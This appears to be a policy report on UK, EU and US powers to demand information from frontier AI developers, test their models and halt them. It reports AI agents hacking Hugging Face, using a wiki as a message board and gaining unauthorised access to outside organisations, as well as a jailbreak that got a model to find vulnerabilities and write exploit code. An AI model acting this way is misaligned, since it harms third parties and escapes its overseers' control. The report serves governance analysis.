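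On 8 September 2026, Sobel brought the Commons a far more ambitious proposal, drafted by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system able to seriously damage the UK's security by overpowering or evading the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Developing one, intentionally or recklessly, would be a crime with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Companies would face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

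The draft would also restrict work that could lead to such a system. Suppliers of computing power would have to record who used it, how much they used and, as far as the supplier knew, why. Developers would have to take precautions against improving certain abilities in their models, including hacking and manipulating people. Automating AI research would be an offence. Inspectors could enter premises and test any AI system there. They could also forbid the company to watch the tests or keep the results, so that it could not learn how to pass them.

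The draft includes two powers to order a halt. The home secretary could issue a suspension notice to someone suspected of breaking the law, if the activity risked contributing to superintelligence. An emergency direction could be issued without any breach, when one of the listed abilities in a model had reached, or was approaching, a level that posed a material risk to the UK's security. It could stop use of the system for up to six months at a time.

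Even this bill might not stop the model in the nerve-agent case. The list includes the ability to develop chemical weapons, but only with no more than nominal human involvement, so a model that helps a human chemist would not qualify. The offences also apply only if a substantial part of an activity's technical or organisational work takes place in the UK. An American company that trained its model in the United States and served British customers from there could probably ignore a direction without committing an offence.

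Private members' bills very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). The government told MLex that a ban was not the "right approach", but it did not rule out narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

### The argument over regulating at the point of use

The government argues for regulating AI where people use it because regulators know the risks in their own fields. A medicines regulator knows what a wrong dose can do and a financial regulator knows how a bank can fail, whichever model is involved. The same model may be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, so judging the model alone can lead to rules that are too strict or too lax. In June the Lords minister added that ordinary cyber defences, which companies can put in place whatever a developer decides, would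 reduce the effect of many of the new models' abilities.

This works well for a hospital's diagnostic tool but badly for the nerve agent, because no sector regulator supervises the criminal user and only the developer could prevent the misuse. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has argued for emergency powers to get information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to their models in a crisis, according to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*.

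A Commons committee reached a similar view on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised AISI's work but found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. It listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt a deployment, and recommended ways to close each one. It argued that a government accountable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept.

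Another objection is that Britain is in a weak bargaining position, because most leading developers are American or Chinese and could respond to a demanding law by releasing their models in Britain late or not at all. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no law on frontier AI at the time, so the figures don't show how many more delays such a law would cause. Ministers would still have to weigh that risk, particularly because British companies need the same models to find and fix their own security flaws. By convention the government replies to a select committee within two months, so its reply is due by mid-January 2027.

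## How the EU AI Office compels information and tests models

The EU's AI Office can require a developer to answer questions and to provide access to a model for testing. AISI and CAISI have neither power. Both powers come from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and the Office has been able to use them since 2 August 2026. Some articles of the Act refer to "the Commission" and others to "the AI Office", but legally the two are the same body.

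The Act already applies in full to models that reached the EU market on or after 2 August 2025. Providers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Frontier developers replace their leading models every few months, so few of the models that worry governments now get the extra time.

### What providers must report without being asked

Under Article 53, in the European Commission's consolidated text, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model and what the tests found. They have to give it to the AI Office only if the office asks for it. Providers must also publish a summary of the training content, adopt a copyright policy, and tell companies that build products on the model what it can and cannot do. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence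 and publish its weights don't have to keep the technical documentation or inform those companies, unless the model has systemic risk.

A provider must notify the Commission, without being asked, within two weeks of knowing that it is developing a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, so the Office can hear about a model while it is still in training.

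The other situation is a serious incident, when Article 55 requires the provider to report relevant information and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The article also requires the provider to test the model, including by attacking it, to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to protect the model against theft. The provider does this testing itself and does not need the Office's approval to release the model. Article 55 does not require the provider to report an alarming test result before anything has gone wrong. If tests showed that a model could help someone make a nerve agent, the provider would record the result in the documentation, which the Office might not see until it asked.

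The threshold for reporting an incident is also unclear. OpenAI notified the EU when one of its agents hacked Hugging Face, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. But it filed no formal report on a later security incident known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An AI agent that breaks into another company's servers without disrupting them may cause none of these.

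The Office has sources besides providers' reports. In July it announced a secure tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on a provider's model and suspect it of breaking the rules, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### Informal dialogue and the Code of Practice

Since 2025 the Office has held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff and a provider discuss how the provider assesses and reduces risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where they are not sufficient. No article of the Act specifically covers the dialogues, but Article 53 requires providers to cooperate with the Commission "as necessary".

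A structured dialogue is a more formal conversation that the Office may, but need not, hold before it demands information or access under the Act. Before requesting access, for instance, the Office can use the dialogue to ask about a provider's internal tests and safeguards. Inviting a provider to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year period within which the Commission can fine the provider for the conduct under investigation.

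How much a provider has to explain depends partly on whether it signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments drafted by independent experts. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, and Meta was the best-known company to refuse. The Commission and the member states have accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act, so signatories can cite it when the Office asks how they meet their duties. Other providers must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Code also requires more unprompted disclosure than the Act. Signatories with systemic-risk models send the Office a report on each model's risks around the time of release, and the Code sets deadlines in days for reporting incidents.

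In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories more trust and tells other providers to expect more requests, and more detailed ones, as Christoph noted. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a reposted Commission statement, describes the benefit as a "reduced burden and increased legal certainty". But the compulsory powers are the same for both groups. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed, and by October they had reportedly each received formal requests.

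### The information request

Under Article 91 the Commission can demand the documentation that a provider keeps under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying with the Act. It cannot ask about a company's research out of general curiosity. But because Article 55 obliges providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, the Office can ask for almost anything that bears on how dangerous a model is.

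The Commission must tell the provider the legal basis and purpose of the request, what information it wants, the deadline, and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

The Commission sets a deadline for each reply and can extend it if the provider gives good reasons before it expires, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Act itself does not fix a number of days. The regulation also sets out the detailed procedure for the Office's evaluations and for cases that may end in a fine. The Commission adopted it on 20 July, and it took effect on 10 August, eight days after the powers themselves, according to the Future of Life Institute's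 *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation also provides for companies to share information in real time through an application programming interface (API), which lets one computer program exchange data with another. The Office could use an API to follow an incident as it develops instead of waiting for a written account.

### The scientific panel's alert

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, most of them academics, advises the Office. Its members serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms, and its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

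Article 90 lets the panel send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk. In the second case, the Commission may designate the model, which imposes the extra duties on its provider. The panel must name a contact at the provider, describe the facts and explain its reasons. An alert needs a simple majority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. One third of the members can authorise a request that the Commission use Article 91 to obtain information the panel needs for its work.

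Panel members can base an alert on information they gathered themselves. A university researcher who finds a dangerous ability in a model can therefore alert the regulator through the panel without waiting for the provider to disclose it. The alert does not oblige the provider or the Commission to act. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after informing the AI Board, which represents the member states.

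The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. It also discussed how well people can monitor models and the prospect of AI systems improving themselves. The Commission's account of the meeting does not mention an alert.

### How the Office can test a model

Article 92 gives two grounds for an evaluation, and the Office must consult the AI Board before relying on either. The Office can evaluate any general-purpose model to check the provider's compliance, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate risks at EU level, without first sending an information request. Under the article, a qualified alert is a typical reason to start such an investigation, but the Office can begin without one.

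The Office can request access to a model without first spending weeks exchanging documents with the provider, which matters if the danger is urgent. Suppose a whistleblower told the Office that a model already on sale in the EU could guide someone through making a nerve agent. The Office could consult the Board and then immediately request access, stating the legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusal.

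The Act mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets testers send the model questions and read its answers, much as a paying customer can. Under the July regulation, the Commission can also ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it. It can ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. On a plain reading, this would include versions of the model without safeguards, if the provider's staff can use them. OpenAI voluntarily gave AISI such versions of its models in 2025.

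The provider must also make sure that technical restrictions do not seriously hamper the tests, and the Commission can set minimum connection speeds. The Commission can also order the provider to stop logging the testers' activity, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise the provider could read the test questions and train the model to pass. The questions may also be sensitive, for example if they come from weapons specialists.

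The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. It can take them directly from the scientific panel, or choose others through an open call or procurement procedure. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. The provider under evaluation can raise concerns about an expert's independence or qualifications, but cannot veto the appointment.

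These conditions may be hard to meet, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have recently worked for the companies that make them or been paid to test their products. The Office's own staff is small, with 40 of its 140 employees working on AI safety in June 2026, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist and a member of the panel, as lead scientific adviser to support its testing. The European Commission (2026) said when announcing its plan for AI and cybersecurity that a separate EU evaluation capacity covering cybersecurity should be operational in 2027. Until then, the Office will probably be less able than AISI to test models in practice, though it has more legal power to do so.

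### Trade secrets

A provider's weights and training methods are among its most valuable secrets, but Articles 91 and 92 do not let it withhold them for that reason. Instead, Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission to keep them confidential. Outside experts have the same duty and must also maintain adequate security. The Commission can dismiss an expert who fails to do so.

The risk of disclosure grows if the Commission opens a case that might end in a fine, because the accused company has a right to see the evidence, which may include a rival's documents. The company receives redacted copies of the documents cited against it. Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the whole file if they agree not to share it with their client. A business that wants its secrets protected has to identify them and justify each claim if the Commission asks. If it doesn't,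 the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, the business has one week to object.

These rules protect a developer's information from competitors but do little to keep it from the regulator. By contrast, the draft American bill on CAISI would bar officials from using a developer's disclosures to regulate its related activities.

### The first requests, August to October 2026

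The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives this date. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, gave a consistent account when she told Euractiv on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition cases, a company can decline to answer a "simple" request without being fined, but under the AI Act, ignoring an Article 91 request is punishable.

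Published accounts differ on when the Commission confirmed the requests. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) dates the confirmation to the Commission's midday briefing on 1 September. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. The September briefing therefore seems to have repeated what was already public.

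Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Euractiv asked Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI whether they had received requests, and none replied before it published, according to Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. On 9 October Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Thirty is a large number for that group. The most likely explanation is that the total includes companies that received only questions about copyright and training data, which the Commission pursued at the same time.

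Virkkunen said in Dublin on 14 October that the safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. On security, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office asked whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. Nemko's summary adds physical protection of the computers and measures to stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model. The Office also asked what access companies give outside evaluators. Mätzler reported that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

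By then the Office was also pursuing OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents during that summer's security tests: the Hugging Face hack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission was in close contact with both (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

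Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Constantin summarised. Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) also reports an October request for more information about the incidents. The October requests may have followed up on requests the companies received in August, but the Commission has not published either set. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to models still being tested, which would undermine the requests if a court agreed.

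### The replies, and whether an evaluation has begun

OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied to the requests. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the Commission was still assessing the replies. Neither the Commission nor the companies have published them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they contain anything the companies had not already disclosed.

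The Commission has not announced an evaluation of any model under Article 92. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission may open formal proceedings against the two companies in December or January. Formal proceedings can lead to a fine, but they do not by themselves give the Office access to a model. To get access, the Office would have to send a request under Article 92, which it can do before or after proceedings open.

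## How the EU can restrict, withdraw or fine, and how long it takes

If the AI Office concludes that a model is dangerous, the Commission can use Article 93 of the AI Act to request safeguards or the model's removal from the EU market. Article 101 lets it fine a provider that refuses. Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce the Act's duties on model providers. A national authority that discovers a dangerous model can ask the Commission to act, but the article does not oblige it to do so.

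### What the Commission can request

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request three kinds of measure from a provider "where necessary and appropriate". The mildest is compliance with Article 53, which covers documentation and copyright, or Article 54, which requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. The second is mitigation, such as stronger safeguards, which the Commission can request only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. The third is restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

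The compliance request does not cover Article 55, which sets out the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. If a provider neglects those duties, the Commission can evaluate the model and then request mitigation, or it can seek a fine for the breach.

The Act sets the fewest written conditions for the most drastic measures. On a plain reading, the Commission could request a withdrawal without evaluating the model first. It would still need good reasons, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate. The Act's preamble, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, also describes withdrawal as a way to enforce a provider's obligations, so a provider that had met all of them could argue there was nothing to enforce. In the nerve-agent case, the Commission could answer that the provider had breached Article 55 by failing to reduce a systemic risk.

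The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. For systems, a withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also takes back or disables what customers already have. The difference is small for a model that runs on the provider's own servers, because the provider can stop serving European customers, but much larger for a model that people have downloaded. Both measures apply only to the EU market, so the provider could keep offering the model elsewhere.

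Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the model has systemic risk, the provider can offer commitments during the dialogue to reduce that risk. The Commission can then make the commitments binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compared this to EU competition law, where companies can settle a case by promising to change their behaviour, without a finding that they broke the law.

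The Commission can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitments, if the decision relied on misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. But Article 101 does not list breaking a commitment as grounds for a fine. To fine the provider, the Commission would have to treat the broken commitment as a failure to carry out a requested measure, or prove the underlying infringement.

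Under *Article 94*, providers also have the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, the checking of products already on sale. An authority must state its grounds and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it takes a measure. When health or safety makes the matter urgent, the authority can act immediately and hear the provider afterwards.

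### Urgent measures

The European Commission can order interim measures, such as temporarily keeping a model off the market, before it has finished investigating. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. This power comes from Article 5 of the Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026, as the Act's articles on model providers do not mention interim measures.

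This is the closest thing in EU law to a quick halt order for a model, but a provider could challenge its legal basis. The AI Act authorised the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations and for cases that may end in a fine. Under the EU treaties, such rules may implement a law but not add to it. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, by contrast, has an article on interim measures in the law itself. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it request a withdrawal, and that the July regulation only sets out how to do so quickly. No court has ruled on this.

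The power to take interim measures was already in the draft the Commission published in March, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). Both versions allow these measures "before opening proceedings" but do not mention them for the period after proceedings open. On a literal reading, the Commission would have to rely on an urgent Article 93 request if a danger emerged during a case.

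### If a provider ignores the request

Under Article 93 the Commission "requests" measures, but it can fine a provider that ignores the request, so in practice the request is an order. The articles on models provide no other penalty. They do not let the Commission switch off a model, make internet companies block it, or charge the provider for each day of delay. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its rules for setting the amount of a fine, but does not authorise such payments.

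The Digital Services Act gives the Commission stronger powers than the AI Act does. It lets the Commission impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover and, for the most serious infringements, start a process in which a national court may temporarily block a service. If a model provider kept refusing to comply with the AI Act, the Commission's main recourse would be to open another case and impose another fine. A wealthy company could continue to serve European customers in the meantime.

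### Fines

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act;
- ignores a request for documents or information, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers;
- fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93;
- fails to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

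The maximum fine in every case is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher once turnover passes €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, or about 11 days of sales. Christoph estimated that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion.

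Article 101 sets no lower maximum for refusing information or access, so a provider that refuses to answer questions about its model faces the same maximum fine as one that refuses to withdraw it. In The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, said that refusing an information request "is finable on its own". Christoph gave a lower maximum for such refusals, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Those figures match a separate tier of fines in Article 99, which Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* lists for misleading information and which does not apply to companies in their role as model providers.

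The fine may be far below the ceiling. The Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, keep the fine proportionate, and take account of any commitments the provider has made, including under the Code of Practice.

Before it decides, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings, which set out the case against it. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The March draft allowed as little as 14 days. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Investigative steps restart that period, but it cannot exceed ten years in total, not counting time spent in court.

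The provider can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, the Court can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act. A challenge does not automatically suspend a decision, so a provider that wanted to keep its model on the market while the Court reviewed a withdrawal would have to persuade the Court to suspend the withdrawal.

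### New powers under the Digital Omnibus

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act but left Articles 93 and 101 unchanged. It entered into force on 27 July, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. For the AI Office, the main change was stronger powers over AI systems, the products that companies build on models.

With some exceptions, the Office is now the only supervisor of systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider or another company in the same group developed the underlying model. The Office also supervises AI that forms part of the largest online platforms and search engines. The exceptions include AI in medical devices and other regulated products, and systems that police forces or courts use.

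The Office has several powers over the systems it supervises that it lacks over models. Its staff can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question employees and seal rooms during an inspection. If the company obstructs the staff, the police can help. The Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, and the Omnibus expressly makes breaking a commitment punishable. The Office also has the general powers of a market surveillance authority under the 2019 regulation. These include ordering a product's withdrawal and, if nothing else would remove a serious risk, making internet companies restrict access to a website.

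The Office can use these powers only to enforce the rules on AI systems, so they do not fully fill the gap left by Article 93, even though most people use a frontier model through its developer's own chatbot. Since 2 December 2026, for example, those rules have banned systems that lack adequate safeguards and foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, but they contain no similar ban on a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent. The requirements for high-risk systems will not begin until December 2027 at the earliest, and an ordinary chatbot would usually fall outside them anyway. To act against a chatbot that gave nerve-agent instructions, the Commission would probably have to rely on model providers' duties, which carry weaker penalties.

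### How long a contested case takes

No case under Article 101 has finished yet, so the best guide to timing is the Commission's record under the DSA. It opened formal proceedings against X on 18 December 2023 and sent preliminary findings almost seven months later, on 12 July 2024. On 5 December 2025, almost two years after opening the case, it fined X €120 million for misleading users with its blue checkmarks, keeping an inadequate advertising archive and obstructing researchers' access to data. X then had 60 working days to explain how it would correct the checkmarks, and the part of the case about illegal content was still open.

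If the Commission opened a case against an AI developer in mid-December 2026 and moved at the same speed, it would send preliminary findings in July 2027 and impose a fine in December 2028. An appeal could add several years. The Commission fined Google in June 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the Court of Justice gave its final judgment on Google's appeal in September 2024.

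One case against one company is only a rough guide to how long others will take. A refusal to hand over documents would be easier to prove than a poor assessment of a model's risks, so a case about a refusal could be much shorter. But AI Office cases could also take longer, because the Commission had years of experience with competition cases when it began enforcing the DSA, and Christoph noted that the DSA team had more staff than the AI Office.

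### The warning of September 2026

On 11 September 2026, while answering questions about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen reported that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. The Commission would not say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU.

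OpenAI had filed a report on one of the incidents, in which its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Regnier declined to say when the Commission received it. A late report could breach Article 55 and itself lead to a fine.

The Commission has not announced any interim measure or any Article 93 request to OpenAI or Anthropic. The next step may be formal proceedings, which Faisal reported could open in December or January.

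The companies may be able to contest a fine over its timing, as well as over whether the Act applies to models still in testing. The main incidents happened before 2 August 2026. At that time, providers already had duties under the Act, but the Commission could not yet fine them. The companies could argue that a fine for that period would be retroactive. The Commission could answer that they were already bound by the duties, and it could base a case on later conduct, such as an incomplete answer to its questions.

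### Whether the threat is enough

The Commission prefers dialogue to formal powers, but dialogue can work only if providers believe that it would use those powers. The DSA offers some evidence that a threat can work quickly. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case about TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos, and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards in the EU. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. In August, 105 days after opening the case, the Commission made TikTok's promise to permanently withdraw the scheme binding. Christoph also argued that other platforms began to take the DSA more seriously after seeing the Commission demand information and publish preliminary findings. On that view, the AI Office needs to use some of its powers early so that providers believe it would use the others.

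TikTok gave up a minor feature, however, whereas a frontier model may provide much of its developer's income. Withdrawing the model would also hurt European companies that depend on it. The Commission would have to consider the US government's reaction too. The Next Web reported that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under another law. A developer that expected the Commission to avoid such a dispute would have less reason to give way.

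The main objection to the EU's system is that models can become much more dangerous before a case ends. AISI found that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every five months. If that continued through a case as long as X's, models would be completing tasks more than 25 times as long by the end. The developer would probably have replaced the model under investigation several times by then. A fine could still deter carelessness with later models, but it would come too late to stop anyone from misusing the original one.

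A request for withdrawal or an interim measure could come within days if the evidence were clear, for instance if a provider's own documents showed that it released a model knowing its safeguards did not work. Otherwise the AI Office would have to test the model first. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Omnibus requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources, subject to the normal budget process, but also adds a large group of AI systems to its work.

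## The export-control order that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026

The United States has no law like the EU's AI Act, but on 12 June 2026 its Commerce Department used export-control law to force two frontier models offline within hours. Export-control law restricts what American companies may send abroad or share with foreigners.

### The warning from Amazon

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the US government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters report in Dawn,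 2026).

Within three days, officials had heard of a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power, so its warning was hard to dismiss as a rival's attack. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that other companies had also raised warnings.

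The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. According to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that evening, that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The person close to the company told Reuters that the administration had contacted Anthropic that same Friday, so it may have had only hours to respond.

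Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but if the results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Officials still had reason to worry about later jailbreaks, because only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, and Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak.

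### The letter of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Until further notice, the company needed a licence to export or transfer the models to any destination or to any "foreign person", according to *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times. The term covers organisations not incorporated in the United States and, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to serve a customer in Berlin or a Canadian student in Boston, or to let its own foreign employees use the models.

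Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

He cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* relayed a different reason, which an unnamed official had given Axios. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps in a few weeks. Semafor also reported American concern that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms provider.

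The order allowed Americans to keep using the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its other models online. Transformer argued that officials knew this would happen and wanted Fable blocked for Americans too. That is plausible, since by Sacks's account officials had already asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable. However, a developer that had already verified its customers' identities could obey the same order and keep serving Americans, including any who wanted to misuse the model.

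Anthropic complied but argued that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It said that no developer could yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop almost every new release. Anthropic did not oppose halt orders as such, but wanted them to follow a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism.

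Many people suspected that the order reflected favouritism or hostility towards particular companies. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

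### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross joined a meeting at the Commerce Department on 15 June, the day after more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, met Lutnick, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction.

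On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, including their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use it again. Fable 5 remained restricted, although it had stronger safeguards. This makes sense if officials cared most about who could reach the underlying model, since Mythos went only to known organisations, while Fable would have been open to anyone with an account. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at the government's request.

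Four days later Lutnick withdrew all the controls. He cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. It also restored Mythos 5 to the approved American organisations and kept negotiating access for its other partners.

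In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with officials on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic says it also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help test them. No federal statute required any of this. CAISI's requests for access had been voluntary, but the next one would come from a department that had already shut down the company's best models.

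Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic reported that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI considered the old safeguards that strong, it is hard to tell how much danger the shutdown removed.

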